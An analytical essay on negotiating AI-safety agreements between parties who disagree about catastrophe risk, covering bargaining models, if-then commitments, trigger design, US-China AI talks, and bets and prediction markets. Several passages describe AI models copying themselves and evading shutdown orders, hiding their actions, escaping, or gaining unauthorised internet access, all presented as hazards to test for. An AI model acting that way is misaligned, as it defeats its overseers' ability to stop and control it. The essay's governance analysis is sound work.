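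It is also doubtful that an AI race meets the requirement that both sides know when the conflict begins. A lab can speed up its work for months before a rival notices, whereas a war usually starts on a day that everyone can name. So there may never be a moment when each side ought to ask why the other is willing to race.

The parties may not agree that a race is wasteful. In the example of the two states, a race is wasteful only because it is dangerous, so a state that sees no danger thinks a race wastes nothing. If neither state saw any danger and each gave itself an even chance of winning, each would demand exactly half of the prize, and neither would gain from a deal.

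A later model, from Fey and Ramsay's *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), is closer to an AI race because either side can start the conflict alone. In this model, mutual optimism isn't necessary for war, since countries that are all pessimistic can end up fighting. Sometimes mutual optimism isn't even sufficient.

In a simplified form of one of their examples, each country has a two-thirds chance of being strong and otherwise has a weakness that a strong opponent can exploit. A strong country beats a weak one 65% of the time, and equals have even chances. Peace gives each side 50, while war gives the winner 100 and takes 10 from each side. A strong country wins 55% of the time on average, so war is worth 45 to it and it would prefer peace.

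But suppose a strong country expects every strong opponent to attack. If its opponent is strong, there will be a war whatever it does. Its decision matters only if the opponent is weak, and then attacking is worth 65 − 10 = 55. So it attacks, and so does every other strong country, although all of them would have accepted peace if they had expected the others to.

An offer to pause AI development could backfire, because a rival that believes only struggling programmes offer pauses will take it as a sign of weakness and speed up. The offer is safer if it comes from a country with an obvious lead, or if a third party asks both sides at the same time.

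### Signs that beliefs are the obstacle

Talks can fail even when the parties' beliefs leave room for a deal. An Army War College article lists three elements of bargaining over war that the political scientist James Fearon identified: uncertainty, the commitment problem and a goal that the sides can't divide. Distrust here means the fear that the other side will secretly break an agreement. A commitment problem can arise even if both sides are honest today and can see everything, because one of them will later have a reason to break the agreement.

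Fey and Ramsay suggest that the First World War may be an example of a commitment problem. The German general Moltke wrote that Germany had to fight while it could still come out fairly well, because its prospects against Russia would be worse in a year or two. AI could create a severe version of this problem. A state can promise to share the benefits of AGI, but perhaps nobody could make it keep the promise once it has won the race.

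A negotiator can look for the signs below. They follow from the reasoning in these models, but nobody seems to have tested them in talks about AI.

| What the negotiator does | If beliefs are the obstacle | If distrust is the obstacle | If commitment is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks each side for its chance of winning | The answers add up to well over 100% | They may add up to about 100% | They may add up to about 100% |
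| Asks what each side would accept if someone could enforce the deal perfectly | The demands still come to more than the prize | The demands fit | The demands fit |
| Offers better inspection | Little changes | The objections weaken | The parties ask what happens after one of them pulls ahead |
| Proposes terms that favour whichever side turns out to be right | Both sides like them | Both ask who will measure the result | Both ask who will make the loser pay |
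| Watches when the talks stall | They stall before a test or product launch that each side expects to help it | They stall over access to sites and records | They get harder as a shift in power approaches |

A good first question is whether the parties' demands would add up to more than the prize even with perfect enforcement. If they would, inspectors and penalties won't produce a deal, and the negotiator should work on the parties' estimates of who is winning or find terms that both sides like because they disagree. If the demands fit, further argument about the probability of catastrophe is probably a waste of time.

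If the parties can't divide the goal, each side says that no share would be enough, whatever its chance of winning. For example, a government might be willing to share the income from AGI but not military superiority. The negotiator then has to find something else of value to add to the deal, such as chips, money or security guarantees.

All of this depends on honest answers, but each side gains by overstating its chance of winning and hiding its fear. A negotiator can ask in private and promise not to pass the numbers on. She could tell the parties only whether their demands leave room for a deal, which would be less useful for bluffing than the numbers themselves. Even so, a party that expects to bargain over the remaining share may exaggerate slightly, which is enough to hide a narrow zone of agreement. If the answers show a small gap between the demands, she should check them against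 what each government does. A state that says it sees no danger but is quietly paying for emergency shutdown plans may accept less than it demands.

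## Writing commitments that take effect only if evidence appears

Two parties that can't agree because each expects events to prove it right may still be able to sign a contingent commitment, a promise that takes effect only if a stated observation, the trigger, occurs. Both can sign because the confident party doubts that the trigger will ever occur and the worried party thinks it probably will.

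### What the condition does to the price

The observation most worth waiting for among the invented forecasts used earlier was an outside evaluator finding, within 18 months, that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The worried party put the chance of this at 60% and the confident party at 10%. Suppose they are discussing a pause that would halve the chance of a catastrophe. Each party would lose 4 from the pause and 100 from a catastrophe.

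The worried party puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, so an immediate pause is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to it. The confident party puts the chance at 1%, so the same pause is worth 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 to it, and it refuses.

Now suppose they would pause only after the finding. The worried party would then put the chance of catastrophe at 26%, and the pause would be worth 13 − 4 = 9. The confident party would put it at 5.5%, and the pause would be worth 2.75 − 4 = −1.25. The lower row shows each party's value multiplied by the chance that party gives to the finding.

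| | Worth to the worried party | Worth to the confident party |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 6 | −3.5 |
| Pause only after the finding | 5.4 | −0.13 |

The condition removes almost all of the loss the confident party expects, but only a tenth of the benefit the worried party expects. The confident party still expects a tiny loss, so the worried party has to add a concession, but one worth 0.2 would be enough.

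Most of this gain comes from the parties' disagreement about how likely the finding is. If the worried party had also put the chance at 10%, the conditional pause would have been worth only 0.9 to it.

Businesses use contingent contracts for the same reason. If the seller of a company expects its sales to double and the buyer doesn't, the buyer can pay a basic price now and more later if sales do double. *Betting on the Future*, a 1999 Harvard Business Review article by Max Bazerman and James Gillespie, recommended such contracts because they let negotiators build on their different forecasts instead of arguing about them. Offering one also tests the seller's honesty, since a seller who won't let any of the price depend on future sales probably doesn't believe his own forecast.

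A negotiator could try the same check on a lab that calls a dangerous result practically impossible. If the lab refuses to promise anything if that result appears, it may be less confident than it sounds. It may also fear a false alarm, so she should ask which test it would trust.

A contingent deal can also remove a reason for delay. In Yildiz's models, two sides put off an agreement because each expects coming events to persuade the other. If the terms depend on those events, neither side has to wait for them before signing.

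Bazerman and Gillespie thought that contingent contracts need a continuing relationship, an outcome that both sides can measure, and a way to enforce the terms. Companies can usually rely on a court to enforce them, but two governments can't. When the trigger occurs, the confident party's estimate of its loss from the promise rises from 0.13 to 1.25. If it had left a third party a deposit of 2, which it would forfeit by not pausing, it would still do better to keep its promise.

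### If-then commitments and conditional treaties

People in AI policy usually call these promises if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky argues for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In one of his examples, if a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get it to do so. Someone who doubts that models will soon have this ability can accept the rule, because it requires little until they do.

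Several leading labs have safety policies under which they name dangerous abilities, test each new model for them, and say which safeguards they will add if they find any. But a lab that makes such a promise alone may fall behind its rivals if it finds one, so it has a reason not to look very hard. The commitment works better if a finding in any lab's model commits all the competing labs to adding safeguards.

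Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed an international version in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Their conditional treaty would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

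One of the treaty's two conditions depends on computing power, which inspectors can measure fairly well but which is only a rough guide to danger. The other depends on whether a risk is unacceptable. That is the right question, but each party's answer depends on how likely it thinks catastrophe is, so the institutes could end up repeating the argument the treaty was supposed to avoid.

### Critch's theorem

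A single trigger is a simple case of a general rule about sharing control. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what instructions two parties with different beliefs and aims should give to a machine that acts for both. His main example was two nations choosing between building a very powerful AI system together and racing to build separate ones. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate the result and suggest using it in contracts and treaties. The machine can be anything that follows a policy, including a corporation.

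A joint policy is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Each party starts with a weight, w₁ or w₂, and the two weights add up to 1. The theorem is that a policy is efficient if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

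Here P₁ is the probability party 1 originally assigned to everything the machine has since observed, given the actions the machine took. E₁ is how well the action would serve party 1's aims, according to party 1's updated beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for party 2.

Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and the worried party gives a warning sign an 80% chance of appearing while the confident party gives it 20%. If the sign appears, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the worried party and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the confident one. Scaling these to add to 1 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the sign doesn't appear, the weights are reversed.

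The proof treats the two parties as one imaginary person. Since the parties can always choose between two policies by lot, every efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of what they originally expect from it, for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Critch then imagines someone who gives probability w₁ to party 1 being right about both the world and what to aim for, and probability w₂ to party 2 being right about both. The policy that maximizes the weighted sum is also best for them. This person would use Bayes' rule, so each observation would raise the probability of whichever party had predicted it better, and these updated probabilities are the changing weights.

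If both parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability and the weights never change. This is John Harsanyi's older theorem, which Critch's result extends to parties with different priors.

Critch and Russell illustrate the difference with a cake. Alice and Bob each value half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If a robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

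A robot with fixed weights cannot produce this result. It would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were at least two thirds, and then it would never favour Bob. With shifting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. But the disagreement has to be large enough. If Alice's and Bob's probabilities for red were 60% and 40%, the weights would move only to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would split the cake whatever its colour.

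### Why the loser may leave

Alice and Bob have bet the cake on its colour, which neither of them otherwise cares about. Critch shows that every efficient policy settles such bets as the observations come in. The party that predicted better gets more of what it wants, and its beliefs also get more weight.

Suppose a joint AI research centre has 100 units of computing power. The worried party wants to use them for safety research, and the confident party wants to build more capable systems. Suppose also that each party values every doubling of its share equally. The efficient policy then divides the units in proportion to the weights, so the worried party gets 80 if the warning sign appears and 20 if it doesn't. Each party thinks it has an 80% chance of getting 80 units and a 20% chance of getting 20. It values that gamble as much as a guaranteed share of about 61 units, so both parties prefer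 it to an equal split.

When the sign appears, the confident party has 20 units. It will leave if it could get the equivalent of 40 by running its own centre. It needn't think it was wrong, because it always gave the sign a one in five chance. Further signs make staying even less attractive. After three independent signs of the same strength, the party's weight is below 2%.

Critch and Russell accept that the arrangement works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after their bets are settled. Critch also lists problems that the theorem leaves open, including what each party could get without a deal.

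One remedy is a smaller bet. If neither party's share can fall below 40, the loser has no reason to leave. The parties would then divide the units 60 to 40 in favour of whichever predicted better. Each values this arrangement as much as a guaranteed 55. The limit removes about half of what they hoped to gain from the bet, but makes them more likely to receive the rest.

The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has finished learning from it. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she might do better to give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. The theorem doesn't ensure honesty either. Critch points out that a party may exaggerate how well it could do alone, or misreport its beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem to matter more to it.

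### Choosing the trigger

A party that controls the evidence can avoid its commitment by hiding that evidence. If a lab promises to pause when its own staff find a dangerous ability, nobody else can tell whether they have found one. The trigger must therefore be something both sides can observe.

Some triggers could be built into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips with an added processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip has been used. Two rival blocs might each supply one of these processors, made to the same specification. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their results differed. Each bloc could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor, though both would still need to trust the casing.

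Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips in production. If they test a random fraction p of all finished devices, their chance of examining at least one of n altered devices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Testing one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but less than a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Secretly training a large model would take many chips, so this check could help enforce a limit on training. It would help much less against theft, because according to Aarne and Petrie, a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

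Either side may also try to manipulate the trigger. A lab that would have to stop can test carelessly, or test a weaker version of its model. A rival that is behind has a motive to raise a false alarm, since that would stop the leader. The agreement can require tests on fixed dates and treat a missed test as a failed one, but it also needs a judge independent of both sides.

Suppose an evaluator detects a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. With three such evaluators whose errors are independent, the combined detection and false alarm rates depend heavily on how many have to agree.

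| Who must report the danger | Chance of a pause if the danger is real | Chance of a pause if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three evaluators to find danger before a commitment takes effect leads to fewer missed dangers and fewer false alarms than relying on a single evaluator, so the worried and confident parties should both prefer it. They would disagree about requiring only one of the three or all three, because the worried party cares more about missed dangers and the confident party more about false alarms. The advantage over a single evaluator shrinks if all three use the same tests, since they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

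If each of two governments appoints one judge, the judges may well disagree. If work continues when they do, the confident side's judge can block any pause, and if work stops, the worried side's judge can force one. A short automatic pause while a third judge decides prevents either side from settling the outcome alone. The chip with paired processors also stops by default when they disagree, so either bloc could halt it by making its own processor misbehave. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a baseline set of rules as a fallback for agreements that run on such chips.

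Timing is harder. In the pause example, stopping after the finding might come so late that it removes only a quarter of the danger instead of half. The conditional pause would then be worth 1.5 to the worried party instead of 5.4. An earlier trigger leaves more time but usually rests on weaker evidence, so it will cause more false alarms. The parties can deal with this by attaching light obligations to early signs and heavier ones to later signs. One instance of a model hiding its actions might trigger an inspection, while evidence that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown would trigger a pause.

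A draft for the second of these might look like this.

| Part of the commitment | Wording that invites a dispute | Wording that is easier to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model shows dangerous autonomy | In a sealed test network, a model copies itself to another computer and is still running an hour after an order to stop |
| Judge | The developer | Two of three named evaluators, within 30 days |
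| Obligation | Appropriate measures | No lab in either country starts a larger training run |
| If the judges don't decide | Nothing stated | The limit applies for 60 days, then lapses unless two evaluators confirm the result |
| End | When the developer is satisfied | When new safeguards stop the same model in two repeated tests |

Precise wording can still leave out a danger that nobody thought to test for, and a lab could then truthfully say that it had broken no promise. Aarne and Petrie expect any technical threshold for deciding which chips to regulate to be imperfect, and want the parties to monitor and renegotiate it. Monitoring and renegotiation also seem sensible for tests of what models can do.

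### Two triggers at American labs

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how fast AI accelerates AI research, which applies if the company either observes or expects that acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its public share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

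A trigger that depends on expectations has advantages for a company deciding when to be careful. Waiting for proof might mean acting too late, and a worried outsider would presumably prefer the earlier date. But such a trigger would work badly in an agreement between rivals, because it brings back the disagreement that the contingent deal was meant to get around. Outsiders also can't check when a company began to expect something.

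An observable version might have been possible. Five days earlier, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An agreement could name a multiple of that earlier rate as the trigger and METR as the judge. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance to accept METR's result without seeing the redacted evidence.

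According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A model reaching the internet is a much better trigger than an expectation, because the company's records can show whether it happened. The pause also shows that a leading lab can stop at short notice. But a competitor or a government could not have relied on the pause beforehand without knowing what would make OpenAI stop, who would decide, and what conditions had to be met before work resumed. Whatever rule OpenAI followed internally, it observed the event itself and had a commercial interest in a short pause.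 It could make a contingent commitment by publishing the rule for the next such event and letting an outside judge decide when the pause ends.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. The two governments held their first such dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States proposed its incident alert system at a meeting in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls, which are among the few things Washington could offer in return for a burdensome promise.

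At the Washington summit later that week, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet set the next exchange for no later than November but didn't define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's one-page statement gave few details (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

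So the governments had a trigger, a serious incident, but hadn't defined it. On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the next round should also cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

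The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why the definition matters. OpenAI's staff learned about the attack from Hugging Face, so a duty to report incidents that a lab detects in its own models would have produced no warning before then. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have known before Washington. The channel would therefore need to accept reports from victims as well as developers, with a deadline that runs from when either finds out.

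*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants named contacts, an agreed classification of incidents, and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok the plan also lacked a role for private companies. This is a serious gap, because the companies will often have the only logs of what their models did.

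The main AI result Bessent described after Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen was an understanding that AI shouldn't take major military action on its own. By 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

This understanding applies at all times, so it isn't a contingent commitment. It would also be very difficult to check, because neither government can see whether a person approved the other's strike, and they could easily disagree about which actions are "major". AsiaOne reports that Bessent insisted competition over AI wouldn't affect the understanding. The leaders' next chance to add detail is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

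### Agreeing on the measure and not on the reasons

The United States and China could promise to keep humans in charge of weapons without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges with different theories of law can often agree on how to decide a case, and he saw advantages in leaving their deeper reasons unstated.

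Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). Some researchers focus on the harm AI does now, and others on the long-term dangers of much more powerful systems. Stix and Maas argued that both groups could support some of the same policies without first settling which problem matters more.

The incident channel fits this description. Sun argues that the two countries needn't trust each other first, only recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but insists that it mustn't "drift toward global governance". A government that fears losing control of AI and one that mostly fears hackers can both want a warning when a model breaks into someone's servers.

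A deal like this does not depend on a trigger whose likelihood the parties disagree about, but it covers only measures that each side already wants for its own reasons, and these usually demand little of either side. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much for global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult. Harjani similarly expects the alert system to do little to slow the competition.

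Such deals can also break when circumstances change. Suppose two governments agree to keep their labs' most advanced models off the internet during training, at a yearly cost of 2 to each. The rule is worth 5 to the worried government, which wants to prevent a model from escaping, and 3 to the confident one, which wants to keep spies from stealing the models. Then a company elsewhere publishes an equally good model for anyone to download. Spies now have less to gain from stealing the labs' models, so the rule is worth only 1 to the confident government, which wants to leave even though the danger of an escape hasn't changed.

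The parties to a contingent commitment know in advance which event will make one of them want to leave, but here they may never have discussed it. The worried government still gains 3 a year from the rule and the confident one loses only 1, so the worried government could save the deal with a small concession. The two are more likely to agree on one in time if the deal sets regular reviews and requires several months' notice before either side withdraws.

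A communication channel can lose its support much faster. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Both governments may want a channel in quiet times because it prevents misunderstandings, but in a crisis one may prefer silence, as a protest or to gain time. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. The governments could start by exchanging a test message every month and reporting minor incidents, so that each would notice if the other stopped answering.

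## Using bets and prediction markets between parties who disagree

A contingent commitment is partly a bet, because the party that doubted the trigger would occur loses if it does. Parties can also bet money without a treaty. In the earlier example, the worried party put the chance that an evaluator would find a self-copying model at 60%, and the confident party put it at 10%. They could trade a contract that pays $100 if the evaluator finds one. At a price of $35, the worried buyer and the confident seller each expect to gain $25.

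Before accepting a bet, each party should consider what the other might know. If the parties share a prior, suspecting that the other knows something they don't can be enough to stop them betting at all.

### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, imagined traders who have already made every exchange that would benefit them all. The traders agree on how to interpret any information that might arrive, and each then receives private information. Milgrom and Stokey proved that if it is common knowledge that everyone would accept a further trade, nobody expects to gain from it. Traders who dislike risk won't make any further trades.

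The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that in some circumstances it would be common knowledge that everyone accepts a certain trade, and at least one trader would strictly gain. Then they could have agreed beforehand to make that trade if those circumstances arose. That agreement would have helped someone and hurt nobody, which contradicts the assumption that they had already made every beneficial exchange.

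Milgrom and Stokey's numerical example is easy to recast as a bet about an AI system. Alice wins a dollar from Bob if the system is dangerous, and he wins a dollar from her if it is safe. A test has five possible results, and they agree on these probabilities:

| Test result | This result and a dangerous system | This result and a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
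| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Alice can tell only which of the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the result, and Bob can tell only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. The actual result is 3. Alice knows it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of danger at two thirds, while Bob knows it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance of safety at two thirds, so both want to bet.

But Bob would recognise result 1 and refuse. So if Alice saw "1 or 2" and Bob accepted, the result would have to be 2. That favours Bob, so Alice should refuse. For the same reason, Bob should refuse if he sees "4 or 5". Alice can now work out that Bob will accept only if he has seen "2 or 3". Since she has seen "3 or 4", the result must be 3 if he accepts, where the chances are even and the bet is worth nothing to either of them. The economist Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark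 that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

The theorem allows traders to start with different estimates of the danger, provided that they have already traded on the difference. Two parties who put the risk at 20% and 1% and have never bet with each other can still make a bet that both expect to profit from. If each knows the other's prior, neither learns anything new from the other's willingness to bet. Once they have bet, private evidence gives them no reason to bet again, as long as they agree on how to interpret evidence.

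Even a public announcement can restart trading if traders disagree about how to interpret it. Milgrom and Stokey show that public news leads to no further trade only if traders assign it the same likelihood ratio, so a burst of trading after a lab publishes test results may mean that traders interpret the results differently. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris 1994) examines more generally how no-trade results depend on traders' priors.

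A bet is also weak evidence of which side is better informed. In Gagnon-Bartsch's model in *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, the direction of trade depends on how the traders' priors differ, and they could still gain from trading in the same direction if they swapped their private information. If a ministry bets on danger and a lab bets on safety, a negotiator learns which way each one leans but not which has seen the better evidence.

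### What a market price measures

A prediction market lets many people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The price of a contract may not match the probability that the average trader assigns to the event, although journalists often treat a price of 10 cents as a 10% probability.

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, studied traders who have limited budgets and care only about their expected profit. Anyone whose estimate is above the price spends everything on "yes", and anyone whose estimate is below it spends everything on "no". If beliefs and budgets are unrelated, the price π settles where

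π = the share of traders whose estimates are above π.

If they are related, the same rule applies to shares of the money.

Suppose worried traders have $10 between them and put the chance of some AI disaster at 20%, while confident traders have $90 and put it at 1%. At a price of 10 cents, the worried traders can buy 100 "yes" contracts, and the confident ones can buy 100 "no" contracts at 90 cents. These orders match, so the price settles at 10 cents, which implies a 10% chance that neither group believes. If the worried traders raised their estimate to 60%, the price would stay the same, because it depends only on each group's share of the money.

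The average belief in this example, weighted by money, is 2.9%. Manski showed that for a price π the average can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π², so at a price of 10% it can be from 1% to 19%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that real traders seldom stake everything they have. If traders have logarithmic utility, so that doubling a trader's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. Under other plausible attitudes to risk, the price usually stays within about one percentage point of that average when traders' estimates span ten points. Steven Gjerstad reached a similar conclusion in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*.

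Wolfers and Zitzewitz tested this with the 2004 American presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while about 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win. Under each set of assumptions they tried, the average probability consistent with both figures was close to 55%.

However, they found that the gap between price and average belief grows when opinions are widely spread and when the average is near zero or one. They warn that the price may be less reliable if opinions fall into two clusters. Opinions about AI catastrophe have all of these features, so the price in a market on catastrophe would be unusually hard to interpret.

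Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects that supporters of these markets never claimed the price was the average belief, only that it was a good predictor. Anyone can check that claim for elections, which have a long record of results, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. A negotiator who wants to know what two parties believe would do better to ask them separately than to read a market price, which also depends on their budgets.

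### Paying before the end of the world

Nobody can collect on an ordinary bet that humanity will die out. The usual solution is for the side that expects humanity to survive to pay first. If humanity survives until an agreed date, the worried side repays the money with interest.

Suppose the worried side puts the chance of extinction within five years at 20%, the confident side puts it at 1%, and both care only about their expected gain. At 5% interest, 100 paid today is equivalent to 127.6 in five years. The confident side expects to receive the repayment R with a probability of 99%, so it needs

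0.99R ≥ 127.6, or R of at least about 129.

The worried side expects to owe the repayment with a probability of only 80%, so it needs

0.8R ≤ 127.6, or R of at most about 160.

Both parties would accept any repayment between 129 and 160, which is equivalent to a loan at between 5.2% and 9.8% interest a year. A disagreement over whether the probability of human extinction is 1% or 20% thus corresponds to a difference of less than five percentage points in the annual interest rate.

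The confident side must also account for the risk that the other side won't repay. If it sees a 3% chance of default each year, its minimum rises from 129 to about 150. Above roughly 4% a year, no repayment suits both sides, even if the worried side is sure it will pay. Many people with ordinary credit records pay more than 9.8% on unsecured loans, so the terms of such a bet may reflect the borrower's finances more than the risk from AI.

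The bet itself makes default more likely, because the worried side benefits only by using the money before the world ends and repaying from later income. If that side saves the 100 at 5%, it will have about 128 when the date arrives and will owe at least 129. If the world ends first, the savings are worthless. But the confident side would like the money kept safe. A house might be good security for the debt because the worried side could live in it in the meantime.

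### The bets people have made

The best-known bet is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* reports that he paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't under human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if ordinary humans are still on the Earth's surface then, so he would win even if AI systems had taken permanent control but left people alive.

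Caplan sees this mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. If he could otherwise earn 2% after inflation, the bet favours him if the probability of doom is below about 35%, and Yudkowsky if it is above that. If money is their only motive, the bet shows which side of 35% each is on, but not whether Caplan's estimate is 10% or one in a billion.

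Yudkowsky was also trying, at least in jest, to save the world by using Caplan's talent for winning bets. Caplan had a perfect record in public bets, and the terms required him to announce Yudkowsky's motive.

For years nobody else took Caplan's offer, but in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* he reports that Greg Colbourn accepted it in 2026. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 1 January 2030. The shorter period makes these terms much worse for the worried side. At a real interest rate of 2%, Colbourn breaks even only if the chance of doom before 2030 is about 46%. Caplan adds that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the time left.

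Colbourn had already made a larger bet with Vasco Grilo, who gives money to animal welfare. Grilo paid €10,000 up front, and Colbourn or his heirs must repay him if any of them are alive at the end of 2027, according to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million.

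Colbourn planned to give the money to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. A worried party can therefore value early money that it won't spend on itself, if it thinks the money might help prevent the catastrophe. But Colbourn also wanted to make a public point, and in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he argues that a smaller sum would have had less impact and mentions an offer to go as high as $250,000. People who bet partly for publicity may accept terms that their beliefs alone wouldn't justify.

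All three bets were still open in early December 2026.

### Betting on earlier events

If the two sides bet on something that will happen before any catastrophe, the winner can collect in the normal way. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes such a bet, agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if real American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, both sides should expect to profit only if MacAskill's side puts the chance of such growth above 20% and Moll's side puts it below.

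This bet is clear and large enough to matter to the people who made it, but it isn't about danger. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich and someone who expects it to make everyone rich and then kill them could both bet on growth. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned specialists, economic effects hardly changed anyone's forecast of catastrophe. Proxies often fail in this way. The events that are easiest to measure, such as growth or test scores, may be ones the two sides agree on, or ones that don't change their views of the danger.

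A bet's wording can also leave too much to judgement. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a $5,000 bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins if there is a year in which one of several conditions plausibly held, and Caplan himself judges what is plausible. Such terms can work between two people who respect each other, but probably not between a lab and a ministry.

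The evaluator's finding about self-copying models is a better subject for a bet, because it would change both parties' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. But it is easier to manipulate. A lab that has bet against the finding gains by hiding the ability, and an employee who has bet on it gains by training a model to copy itself. The parties would need the same outside judges and fixed test dates as in a contingent commitment.

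### Markets that advise on a decision

A government might want to know how a policy would change the risk. Robin Hanson, who argues that rational people should share priors, has also proposed decision markets for this purpose. In one version, people trade contracts on an outcome under each of two policies. The government adopts the policy with the better forecast, and the organisers cancel all bets on the other policy and refund the money. Hanson would go further and let voters choose a measure of national welfare, then use markets to choose the policies expected to raise it.

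A market on whether there will be a serious AI accident next year could have one set of contracts that applies if the government pauses AI development and another that applies if it doesn't. The difference between the two prices may not show what the pause would achieve.

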